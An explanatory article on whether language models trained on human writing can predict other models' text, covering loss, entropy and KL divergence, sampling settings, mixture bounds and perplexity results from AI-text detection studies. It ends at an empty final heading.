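# Whether language models trained on human writing can predict the output of other language models

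## What it means for one language model to predict another

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every word that could come next. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, adjusting it until its probabilities fit what the writers wrote. For most of the field's history those writers were people, but the web now also holds AI-written text, so training on human writing alone is a stricter condition than it once was. Suppose a model trained under that condition, with no prior training on chatbot text, receives half a page of a chatbot's answer to a question about mortgages, cut off mid-sentence. The question is how good its probabilities for the chatbot's next word are.

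Whether one language model predicts another well depends on what counts as a good prediction, and three terms help make that precise. The *predictor* is the model that assigns probabilities to text it did not write. The *generator* is the model that wrote the text. A *human-only model* is one trained on text that contains no, or almost no, language model output.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In a toy version with four candidate words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one of these words at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer phrase. Any model that predicts the next word can therefore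 also generate text.

Real models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are close to whole words, but the German word "Energieinhalt" takes three tokens. Figures per token are therefore comparable only between models that split text the same way.

The standard score for a predictor is its *loss*, also called cross-entropy. At each position, the predictor's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The toy model scores 1.2 bits if the next word is "all" and 3.6 bits if it is "that". The loss is the average score over the whole text, and lower is better. *Perplexity* expresses the same quantity as a number of equally likely choices. It is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8.

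No predictor can bring the loss to zero when the writer chooses words partly at random. If the four words occur with the toy probabilities, even a predictor that knows those probabilities exactly will have an average loss of 1.75 bits. This minimum is the *entropy*. Any loss above it is the predictor's *excess loss*, which a better predictor could avoid.

In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence had 60 players guess the next token of random web documents. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time, while OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 was right 49% of the time on the same documents. They attribute the gap to predicting being a different task from writing, since a predictor has to spread its probability over every reasonable continuation and a writer needs only one. When the text comes from another model, the equivalent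 measure is *top-1 agreement*, the share of positions at which the predictor's most likely token is the one the generator produced.

### Where chatbot text comes from

Pretraining on a large corpus produces a *base model*, which only predicts text. Given the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a base model may continue with the answer or with more quiz questions, since web pages contain both. Jurafsky and Martin list the stages that turn it into a chatbot: training on instructions paired with good responses, training on pairs of responses labeled with the one that people or another model preferred, and reinforcement learning on problems with a checkable answer. A model that has gone through some or all of these stages is called a *post-trained model*, and it answers questions like the one above.

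The text also depends on how the program picks a token from the probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the likeliest. *Temperature* is a milder adjustment. Before a model has probabilities it has raw scores, one for each token, and the program divides them by a number τ before converting them:

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_i is the score of token i, and τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at τ = 1 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10, the four words in the example are nearly equally likely.

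*Nucleus sampling*, or top-p sampling, cuts off the tail of the distribution instead. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescaling those probabilities. With p = 0.9, the toy model keeps "all", "the" and "your", which sum to 0.92, and can never write "that". Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* illustrate the difference with exaggerated examples. From "The city of Paris is", greedy decoding gives "the capital of France", sampling from the full distribution gives "accordion Tuesday gravel", and nucleus sampling gives "known for its stunning architecture".

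These settings greatly change a text's measured difficulty. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a base model, continue the openings of web documents to produce 5,000 passages under each setting, then computed their perplexity under the same model. The table gives these perplexities converted to bits.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.58 |
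| Only the 40 likeliest tokens allowed | 6.88 | 2.78 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 3.36 |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 3.63 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 3.71 |
| Full distribution, temperature 1 | 22.73 | 4.51 |

The same model can produce text that is much easier to predict than human writing, or considerably harder, depending on the sampling settings. The claim that "machine text is predictable" therefore means little without those settings.

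### Three meanings of "transfers"

The claim that a predictor trained on human text transfers to machine text may mean only that its loss on machine text is low. For example, *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) used GPT-2 to score AI text that Mistral-7B had rewritten in a human style, and found a perplexity of 9.03, against 23.69 for the human reference text. GPT-2 dates from 2019, well before chatbots were common, so it had little chance to learn their style. The paper warns that such a low perplexity may partly reflect stereotyped grammar or register. The result also does not show how much lower a better predictor's perplexity could be.

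A stronger claim is that the excess loss is small, meaning that the predictor does nearly as well as one that knew the generator's exact probabilities, and that extra training on the generator's text would improve it little. Checking this claim requires both the predictor's loss and the generator's entropy.

Most people outside the field would take prediction to mean forecasting what a particular model will answer or which option it will choose.

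The GPT-2 experiment separates all of these because the predictor and generator are the same model. When text is sampled from the full distribution, the predictor's probabilities are exactly the ones used to generate the words, so its excess loss is zero on average and no training could improve it. Its loss is still higher than on human writing, and nobody can say in advance which words will appear. On greedy text, the loss is only 0.58 bits, but all of it is excess, because greedy decoding leaves nothing to chance and the entropy is therefore zero. A predictor that had learned that the most likely token always comes next would have zero loss. Greedy text can also be forecast perfectly, since taking the most likely token at every step reproduces it word for word.

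Average loss per token is also a poor measure of how well a predictor anticipates the generator's decisions. Suppose a generator writes a 500-token reply that always ends with "yes", and a predictor matches its probabilities exactly until the last token, where it gives "yes" and "no" even odds. The predictor's excess loss is one bit on that token, or 0.002 bits per token over the whole reply, even though it does no better than chance on the word that matters most to the reader.

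### Two kinds of distribution shift

A language model predicts the next token, x, from the text so far, c. Any body of text has a distribution of contexts, p(c), and a distribution of next tokens given each context, p(x | c). Text written by a machine can differ from human writing in either distribution, and the two kinds of difference affect prediction in different ways.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) estimates how much users' prompts shift across 192 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar sets. If only the distribution of contexts, p(c), changes, a predictor with the correct p(x | c) doesn't need to revise it. Its difficulty is that it has seen few examples of the new contexts, and more human text from those contexts would help.

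If p(x | c) changes, more human text does not help at all, because a predictor can be perfect about what people write after a given passage and still be wrong about what a chatbot writes there. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) provides fairly clean evidence of this. The researchers cut 1,024 Reddit threads just before a user's comment, had base and post-trained versions of the same models write the comment, and computed each model's perplexity on the real comments and on its own. Qwen2.5-14B's perplexity was 12.9 on human comments and 16.5 on its own before post-training, and 32.2 and 2.8 after. Because the threads were the same, the change is mostly in the probabilities the model assigns to what follows them, though the post-trained version was also instructed to imitate the user. Post-training changed Mistral's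 24-billion-parameter model less, from 10.7 and 17.2 to 13.4 and 10.4. None of these figures is a base model's loss on text from its post-trained version, because each model scored only the human comments and its own.

Half a page of chatbot prose usually involves both kinds of shift, and one increases the other, because every token the generator adds becomes part of the context for the next. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the high perplexity of fully sampled text to unlikely words, which accumulate and create contexts from which the model cannot return to anything like human writing.

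Prediction also depends on how much of the context the predictor is given. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a user asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply may be unsurprising to a predictor that sees the request, but without it, the open model Falcon gave the reply a perplexity score well above the average for both human and machine text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats this problem more generally and separates shifts that a model can detect in the text from shifts in variables that it cannot capture. So in the mortgage example, it matters whether the predictor receives the customer's question along with the half page of answer.

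### Extra training and in-context adaptation

Without further training, a predictor can still improve as it processes more of a text. This is *in-context adaptation*, and it leaves the predictor's weights, the numbers inside the network, unchanged. *Extra training* changes those weights using text from language models. Jurafsky and Martin describe the mechanism of in-context adaptation for prompts, which change only the context and the network's internal activity. Repetition is a simple example. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase repeats, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to its next repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

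Kang and colleagues suggest a way to picture the process for richer features than repetition. They treat a base model as a mixture over possible writers. With z standing for the writer, and a sum in place of their integral:

p(x | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) · p(x | c, z)

The opening words of a text fit many writers, so the model spreads its probabilities over many continuations. By the end of half a page, p(z | c) has narrowed to fewer writers, and the predictions narrow with it. A model trained only on human writing has no chatbot among its writers. The nearest match might be a careful help-desk employee or an encyclopaedia writer, and only experiments can show how much accuracy is lost by using that match instead. On this account, the loss on the first sentence of a chatbot's answer measures something different from the loss on the tenth, and a single average over the page mixes the two.

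### Uses that depend on the answer

People already use one model on another's text in several ways, which depend on different meanings of transfer. Researchers who use perplexity to measure fluency need to know whether a low score reflects good prose or merely narrow prose. Detection relies on models finding each other's text predictable. Hans and colleagues divide a text's log-perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to a second model, assuming that the two models resemble each other more than either resembles a person. They report catching over 90% of ChatGPT samples while mislabelling 0.01% of human ones. Such errors affect the people whose writing is mislabelled. In its study of distribution shift, *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that a different kind of detector, a trained classifier, labelled 3,019 of 5,000 human-written samples as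 machine-written with near certainty. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one keeps or rejects them. This saves time only to the extent that the small model's probabilities match the large one's, so excess loss is the relevant measure. Someone who wants to know how a model will respond to a request before anyone sends it needs a forecast of the response itself, which a low average loss does not guarantee.

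## What probability theory says about the transfer

A predictor's loss on a generator's text equals the generator's entropy plus the predictor's excess loss. Machine text can have lower entropy than human writing, and so be easier to predict in principle, while the predictor's excess loss on it is higher.

### How the loss divides

Take one position in a text. Let g(x) be the probability that the generator gives to token x there, and q(x) the probability that the predictor gives it. If x comes next, the predictor scores log2(1/q(x)) bits. That happens with probability g(x), so the expected loss is

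L = Σ_x g(x) · log2(1/q(x))

Since 1/q(x) is the product of 1/g(x) and g(x)/q(x), the logarithm splits into a sum, and the loss splits with it:

entropy = Σ_x g(x) · log2(1/g(x))

excess loss = Σ_x g(x) · log2(g(x)/q(x))

The entropy depends only on the generator's probabilities, so no predictor can reduce it. The excess loss is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from generator to predictor, written KL(g ‖ q). By Gibbs' inequality, it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. For a whole text, the entropy and the excess loss are each summed over positions and averaged over the contexts the generator produces.

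These are expected values, but the value measured on a single long text is likely to be close. *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities* (Radvand, Abdolmaleki et al., 2025) proves that the chance of a deviation of a given size shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that each model gives every token either zero probability or at least some small minimum. If the predictor gives zero probability to a token that the generator can produce, the expected loss is infinite. This rarely happens with language models, because they turn scores into probabilities using an exponential, which is never exactly zero.

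If a company offers a chatbot only through a website and keeps its probabilities private, anyone with an open model can compute that model's loss on the chatbot's replies, but not the chatbot's entropy or the excess loss.

Excess loss also determines how easily a test can identify which model wrote a long text. Radvand and colleagues decide which of two models wrote a text by checking which has the lower loss on it. If the divergence per token stays above some minimum, however small, the test's error rates fall exponentially with the length of the text. An excess loss that barely affects next-word prediction can therefore be enough to identify the generator of a text many pages long.

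### A worked example

Suppose people continue a passage with one of three words, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a predictor has learned these probabilities exactly. Its loss on human text is 1.49 bits, which is all entropy, so its excess loss is zero.

A chatbot continues the same passage with the same three words, but its probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The predictor still scores 1 bit, 1.74 bits and 2.32 bits on the three words, and now the cheapest one comes up much more often:

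0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.74 + 0.05 × 2.32 = 1.18 bits

The predictor's loss falls from 1.49 bits on human text to 1.18 bits on the chatbot's text. None of the loss on human text is avoidable, but the chatbot's entropy is only 0.88 bits, so 0.29 bits of the loss on its text, about a quarter, is avoidable. A researcher who measured only the loss might wrongly conclude that the predictor handles machine text better than human text.

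### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Sampling settings can produce this gap even when the generator has learned the same probabilities as the predictor. Applying a temperature of one third to the human probabilities gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, which are almost the same as the chatbot's probabilities above. The table shows the probabilities of the same three words under other settings. Each figure is rounded separately, so some rows add up to 0.99 or 1.01.

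| Setting | Generator's probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Excess loss (bits) | Predictor's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.415, 0.322, 0.263 | 1.56 | 0.03 | 1.58 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.49 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | 1.23 | 0.08 | 1.31 |
| Greedy decoding | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.8 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.28 |

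As the temperature drops below 1, the entropy falls faster than the loss, and the difference between them is the excess. If the two models differ only in temperature, dividing the predictor's scores by the same temperature removes the excess. The predictor then reproduces the generator's probabilities exactly, with no change to the predictor's weights.

Nucleus sampling keeps tokens with a total probability of s and multiplies each one's probability by 1/s, so the excess loss is log2(1/s) bits per token. Since s is at least the threshold p, the excess is at most log2(1/p), which is 0.15 bits per token at p = 0.9 and 0.07 bits at p = 0.95. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, at most 0.07 of GPT-2's 3.71 bits per token at p = 0.95 can be excess.

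### Why some differences cost more than others

The KL divergence is asymmetric because it weights each token by how often the generator produces it. Suppose the predictor gives the word "Certainly" a probability of 0.001 at the start of a reply, while the chatbot opens a fifth of its replies with it. If the other words have the same relative probabilities in both models, the excess loss at that position is 1.27 bits. If the numbers are swapped, so that the predictor gives the word a probability of 0.2 and the chatbot opens one reply in a thousand with it, the excess loss is 0.31 bits.

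If the chatbot drops the word entirely, the predictor's excess loss is 0.32 bits, the most that avoiding that word can add. The excess has no such limit when the chatbot favors a word to which the predictor gives a low probability. It keeps growing as that probability shrinks, and reaches 3.26 bits at one in a million.

The effect of post-training on prediction therefore depends on what it changes. Removing slang, typos and digressions raises the predictor's loss only slightly, because it takes away things the predictor already assigned probability to. Adding habits that people seldom have raises the loss much more, at least until the text contains enough examples for the predictor to assign them a higher probability.

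Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, use a measure with the same direction. They find the token and context where the machine's probability exceeds a human writer's by the largest factor, and choose the human writer for whom this factor is smallest. Since the KL divergence averages the logarithms of such ratios, the excess loss cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest one. In the three-word example, the largest ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the excess loss is at most 0.68 bits. The actual figure is 0.29. Li and colleagues also show how much editing would hide the difference. In the example, replacing 37.5% of the chatbot's words with suitably chosen ones would make its text statistically identical to human text.

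### When two models' errors help and when they hurt

So far the predictor has matched human writing perfectly, which no real model does. Suppose people still use the three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the predictor and the generator have both learned 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, underestimating the probability of the least common word. Each model then has an excess loss of 0.07 bits on human text and zero on the other's text. A perfect model of human writing would have an excess loss of 0.06 bits on the generator's text. If two models share the same error, making one of them a better model of people can therefore make it worse at predicting the other.

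Suppose instead that the predictor has overestimated the least common word and learned probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its excess loss on human text is 0.04 bits, and the generator's is still 0.07. But the predictor's excess loss on the generator's text is 0.19 bits, more than the other two combined.

Models with similar designs and training text plausibly make many of the same simplifications, particularly about rare words. Errors that come from different data or different random starting weights should be less likely to match. A low loss on human text doesn't show whether shared or unshared errors dominate, since both predictors in these examples do well on it.

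### The mixture bound

The calculations above treat the predictor's probabilities as fixed, but a predictor can also infer what kind of writer produced the text. Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture over possible writers, which implies a limit on the extra prediction error from having to infer the writer.

Suppose the predictor is an ideal mixture, and before the text begins it gives a weight of w to a source that behaves exactly like the generator. The probability it gives to a whole text is a weighted sum over all its sources. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least the contribution from the matching source:

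q(text) ≥ w · g(text)

Taking negative logarithms gives

predictor's total loss ≤ generator's total loss + log2(1/w)

The generator's total loss on its own text is, on average, the entropy. The excess loss over the whole text is therefore at most log2(1/w) bits, however long the text is. If w is one in a million, this bound is about 20 bits, which is 0.2 bits per token over the first 100 tokens and 0.02 bits per token over 1,000.

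Raising a one-in-a-million possibility to roughly even odds takes about 20 bits of evidence, because each bit doubles the odds and 20 doublings multiply them by about a million. The exact weight initially given to a source matters little, because the evidence needed grows only logarithmically as that weight shrinks. A source that is a thousand times rarer needs only about 10 more bits. A prompt that shows that an AI assistant is replying may also raise the weight before the reply begins.

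The assumption is that the predictor has learned, from human text, a source like the generator. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* explicitly requires the true source to belong to the class that the mixture covers. Under that condition, it shows that no other predictor can have significantly smaller bounds. If the mixture gives the true source a weight w of zero, log2(1/w) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

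A weaker guarantee holds when the match is imperfect. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) states the bound relative to whichever source in the mixture predicts the text best. Suppose the best source is a careful help-desk employee whose probabilities differ from the chatbot's by 0.29 bits per token, as in the three-word example. Over 1,000 tokens, the expected excess is at most 20 bits for identifying the employee plus 290 bits for the difference between the employee and the chatbot. As the text gets longer, the 20 bits add less per token, but the difference still adds 0.29 bits per token.

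Human writing includes many polite, well-organized explanations, but to closely match a chatbot's output it would also need the same narrow range of phrasing. Post-training made the Reddit comments written by Qwen2.5-14B far more predictable to the model itself, and few human commenters seem likely to be that repetitive.

In theory, a mixture can avoid missing the true source by including every possible one. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) describes *Solomonoff induction*, a mixture over all computer programs that gives more weight to shorter ones. A language model is a computer program, so it has positive weight in the mixture and the bound applies. But a model with 14 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes 224 billion bits to write down directly. A shorter description probably exists, but it would have to be millions of times shorter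 for the bound to be useful for a page of text. The mixture is also impossible to compute, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce the text and which will run forever.

### When the predictor is only approximately a mixture

Real predictors come from training, which gets close to the ideal mixture without reaching it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the bound survives. Let η be the total excess loss of the trained predictor, compared with the ideal mixture, on a text drawn from the training distribution. They prove that the total excess loss on a source with weight w is at most about

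1.6 × (log2(1/w) + η/w)

Because the bound divides η by w, it can be very large even when η is tiny. An error of a thousandth of a bit over a whole text is practically undetectable on the training distribution. But if w is one in a million, η/w is 1,000 bits, and the bound allows about 1.6 bits of excess per token over 1,000 tokens.

Li and Teng construct cases in which losses of this order occur. In a simplified example with two symbols, a certain opening appears in one training text out of a million. A faulty predictor works normally except after this opening, where it guesses the next 1,000 symbols at random. This adds at most 1,000 bits to the loss on one text in a million, or 0.001 bits per text on average, so correcting the fault would barely reduce the training loss. If a new source always begins with that opening and then continues completely predictably, the predictor loses one bit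 on each of the 1,000 symbols.

This is a worst case, and nothing in ordinary training steers errors to where they do the most damage. If the test sources appear at the same rates as in training, the average extra loss from imperfect training is at most η. Li and Teng also cover the cases in between, where no source is more than C times as common in testing as in training and the extra loss is on the order of log2(C) + C·η. They report that AI tools drafted all the proofs, which they then checked and revised.

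This result makes it more important whether a model was trained only on human writing or on the recent web. If 1% of the training text comes from sources like the generator, identifying the source takes under 7 bits and the multiplier on η is 100. If the share is one in a million, identification takes 20 bits and the multiplier is a million. A little chatbot text in the training data can therefore greatly improve the guarantee, even though it hardly changes the average training text.

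### Does prediction require repeating the computation?

A separate objection is that the only way to learn what a chatbot will say may be to run the computation that produces its words. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines this property for cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change in steps according to a fixed rule. An automaton is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to know its state after n steps is to run all n steps. If a language model's answers were irreducible, predicting them exactly would take as much work as producing them.

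The objection is strongest when the generator reasons at length before answering and the reasoning is hidden. Most language models are transformers, which compute the probabilities for each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) draws on a proof that a circuit of constant depth can compute the result of such a pass. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit on depth. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a proof that a transformer writing T steps can simulate any logic circuit of size T. A generator that writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning may therefore have done a computation that a predictor cannot do in the single pass before the first word of the answer.

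If all of the text is visible, the predictor is in a much better position. The generator computes each set of probabilities in one pass over the text so far, and a predictor of the same size can do as much computation at the same point. It can also read any reasoning in the text, but it doesn't have the generator's weights.

Good probabilities require much less than an exact forecast, which answers the objection. Programs that sample text usually take their randomness from a *pseudorandom number generator*, which expands a short seed into a long series of numbers that look random. With a 64-bit seed, an observer with the model's weights and unlimited computing power could try every seed until one reproduced the text so far, and would then often know the rest. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain why this doesn't help observers with limited computing power.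 If the number generator is cryptographically secure, no reasonably fast method can predict its next output noticeably better than guessing. The generating model's token probabilities are then the best practical forecast, and a predictor can match them without knowing which token will come next.

Irreducible processes can also be predictable in outline. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld *coarse-grain* cellular automata, replacing the detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only some of the information. They do this for automata in every standard class, including one that can carry out any computation and is known to be irreducible. A text predictor can take similar shortcuts. It may be unable to multiply two four-digit numbers but still be nearly certain that the next few tokens are digits.

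*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) points out that coarse-graining does not recover small-scale details, and that it seems not to work at all on an automaton called rule 30. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of 64-cell automata after 48 steps. The models soon predicted rule 15, which is periodic, almost perfectly, but learned essentially nothing about rule 30. For rule 54, which produces complex but partly regular patterns, the loss fell slowly as the models learned more of the structure. Most chatbot prose is presumably more like rule 54, while the final answer to a hard calculation may be more like rule 30.

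Even when the predictor has no shortcut, its loss in bits is limited. If it knows that the generator answers "yes" to 90% of similar questions but cannot tell which ones, it loses 0.47 bits per answer on average. If it cannot work out a four-digit answer and treats every number as equally likely, it loses about 13 bits, which hardly changes the average over a long reply. The argument from computation is therefore a serious obstacle to forecasting a model's decisions but only a minor one to achieving a low average loss.

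### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. The writer only has to multiply, but a predictor reading from left to right has to factor the product, which is far harder for large primes.

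Finzi and colleagues illustrate the same asymmetry with a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the evidence, while a predictor has to infer the murderer from the evidence. They also tested it by running rule 30 for four steps on a random row of 32 cells and training a model to predict the result from the starting row with some of its cells hidden. The loss eventually reached its minimum of one bit per hidden cell, but the computation needed to get there grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model were trying every combination of their values. Producing the data took four steps no matter how many cells were hidden.

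Yudkowsky concludes in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text is a harder task than being a human. Readers who reviewed the essay on the forum LessWrong mostly accepted that the pressure to improve does not stop at human ability, but several disputed the comparison. One objected that the task of being human has no ceiling at human ability either, since a more intelligent person is better at predicting and at achieving goals. Another exchange concerned how little the lowest possible loss reveals about the loss that a particular system will reach, which seems right for predicting machine text as well. As the example of the prime numbers shows, perfect prediction can be extremely hard, but most pages contain few puzzles of this kind, and a predictor can do well on average while failing all of them.

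The asymmetry should also be smaller when the writer is a language model. A novelist can keep the murderer's name in mind for 300 pages without writing it down. A model that writes without hidden reasoning has no such private memory, because its only random choices are the tokens it outputs, and everything else follows from its weights and the text so far. Until the name appears, the model has only probabilities for each suspect, which a predictor can try to match from the same clues. If the model first plans the plot in hidden reasoning, it may choose the murderer there, and the predictor must then infer the name from the clues.

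## How well models predict text they did not write

Most of the evidence on how well one model predicts another's text comes from research on detecting AI writing. These studies usually use a separate model to measure the perplexity of human and machine passages, which is lower when the text is easier to predict. The separate model is often GPT-2, which is small, free to download and older than the chatbots whose text it scores. It usually predicts machine text better than human text, but the gap varies a great deal with the generator and the genre, and sometimes the human text is easier to predict.

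### GPT-2 as the predictor

The widest gap is in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, where GPT-2's perplexity was 9.03 on Mistral-7B's rewrites and 23.69 on human text. This Mistral is an unusual generator because the paper had fine-tuned it to make AI text sound human. The model overshot that goal, and its passages were longer than the human ones (77.9 words on average against 50.8) and more repetitive (lexical diversity of 0.510 against 0.783). The repetition would by itself lower GPT-2's perplexity.

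The same paper trained BART-large, an older and much smaller model, on the same task. BART's passages matched the human ones almost exactly in word length and lexical diversity. The perplexity of BART's passages under GPT-2 was 27.15, slightly higher than that of the human passages.

The gap is smaller for ordinary machine text. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, scored 200 texts from M4, a benchmark that covers how-to guides, Wikipedia, Reddit, scientific abstracts and peer reviews. Most of the machine text came from Bloomz, an instruction-tuned model from 2022. GPT-2's perplexity averaged 40.0 on the human texts and 30.2 on the machine texts, with standard deviations of 19.3 and 12.2, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

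Human and machine texts in such collections may differ in subject as well as authorship. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) held the subject constant by having three commercial models rewrite 300 personal narratives, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. He sampled the models at temperature 0.7 and instructed them to improve each story while preserving its meaning. Perplexity under the smallest GPT-2 fell from 22.8 for the originals to 17.7 for the rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

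GPT-5.4 lowered the stories' perplexity the most but changed their style the least, as measured by 13 features such as word length and comma frequency. Gemini did the opposite. A model can apparently change a text's style a lot and leave it almost as hard to predict.

Length is another possible confounder, because chatbots tend to write longer answers than people do and a model's predictions improve as it gets more context. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) matched each human answer with a machine answer of similar length, within 20% by word count. Their two collections contained answers from ChatGPT on subjects including finance and medicine, and answers from Mistral-7B to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Using GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo models as predictors, they report an *AUROC* of about 0.91, where chance would give 0.5. This means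 that a randomly chosen machine answer has lower perplexity than a randomly chosen human answer about 91% of the time. The gap therefore remains after length matching, at least for question answering.

Model-written text is not always easier to predict than human text. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to rewrite film reviews in a different style, keeping the main idea and roughly the original length. The human reviews had a GPT-2 perplexity of 42.35. Rewrites by five of the models scored lower, but those by Phi-3-medium, Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, at 47.28, 49.32 and 56.08. The table collects the GPT-2 results, and its last column converts each pair of perplexities to a difference in loss.

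| Human text | Generator | Human perplexity | Machine perplexity | Difference (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,390 passages of mixed prose | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to sound human | 23.69 | 9.03 | −1.39 |
| The same passages | BART-large, fine-tuned likewise | 23.69 | 27.15 | +0.20 |
| Five genres (200 texts in all) | Mostly Bloomz | 40.0 | 30.2 | −0.41 |
| 300 personal narratives | GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 17.7 | −0.37 |
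| The same narratives | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8 | 20.7 | −0.14 |
| The same narratives | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 | 21.8 | −0.06 |
| 1,000 film reviews | Llama-3.1-8B (lowest of eight) | 42.35 | 27.24 | −0.64 |
| The same reviews | DeepSeek-R1 (highest of eight) | 42.35 | 56.08 | +0.41 |

Every difference is well under one bit per token, except for the fine-tuned Mistral. GPT-2 can also predict text from models released years after it. Its loss is lower on GPT-5.4's stories than on the stories people wrote.

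The clearest failure in these experiments came when Phi-3-mini simplified scientific abstracts for a general audience. Yusupov and colleagues found that GPT-2's perplexity was 640.10 on Phi-3-mini's text and between 16.06 and 31.49 on text from the other seven models. When the models wrote abstracts from a title alone, the perplexity was 290.54 for Phi-3-mini and between 14.40 and 37.47 for the others. Neither task had a human baseline.

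Yusupov and colleagues attribute the failure to severe incoherence, probably from too little training on technical text. Phi-3-mini's simplifications also shared few word sequences with the original abstracts, and on a separate test of truthfulness the judge accepted only 5% of its answers, compared with at least 67% for the other models. Results this poor could also come from a faulty set-up, especially since the same model's film reviews were unremarkable. In either case, being machine-written did not make the output easy for GPT-2 to predict.

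Averaging perplexities exaggerates such failures. If 95 texts have a perplexity of 25 and five garbled ones have a perplexity of 12,000, the mean perplexity is 624. Averaging the losses in bits and then converting to perplexity gives 34. A mean of 640 may therefore come from a model that usually writes normal prose and occasionally writes nonsense.

### What a lower perplexity leaves open

None of these comparisons measures excess loss, because none reports the generator's entropy. GPT-2's perplexity of 17.7 on GPT-5.4's stories corresponds to a loss of 4.15 bits per token. If GPT-5.4's entropy were 4 bits per token, GPT-2 would predict the stories almost as well as possible, but if it were 1.5 bits, nearly two thirds of GPT-2's loss would be avoidable.

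The second case is more plausible. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, post-trained Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 2.8 on its own Reddit comments, or about 1.5 bits per token. Sampling settings narrow the output further. Van Nuenen used a temperature of 0.7, and Baidya and colleagues used the same temperature for their Mistral answers, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. Both settings lower the loss of any predictor that gives high probability to roughly the same tokens as the generator. Without them, the gap can reverse, as it did for GPT-2's own unrestricted samples.

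GPT-2's loss on human writing does not measure entropy either, since a stronger predictor would have a lower loss on the same stories. The true entropy is unknown because nobody knows the exact probabilities of a human writer. Each loss is the sum of the text's entropy and GPT-2's excess loss, so the difference of 0.37 bits between the human stories and GPT-5.4's versions could come from a difference in entropy, in excess loss, or in both.

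Some of the apparent predictability of formal machine prose may also come from measuring loss per token, because machine text tends to use longer words. In *Please Make it Sound like Human*, the AI passages that the models had to rewrite averaged 5.84 characters per word, against 5.09 for the human originals. A long or rare word often takes several tokens, and those after the first are usually easy to predict. For example, a short word might be a single token with a loss of 8 bits, while a long word has a loss of 9 bits on its first token and half a bit on each of two more. The long word is harder to predict, with a total loss of 10 bits, but its average loss per token is 3.3 bits. Loss per character would avoid this problem, but these studies report perplexity per token.

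### The missing prompt

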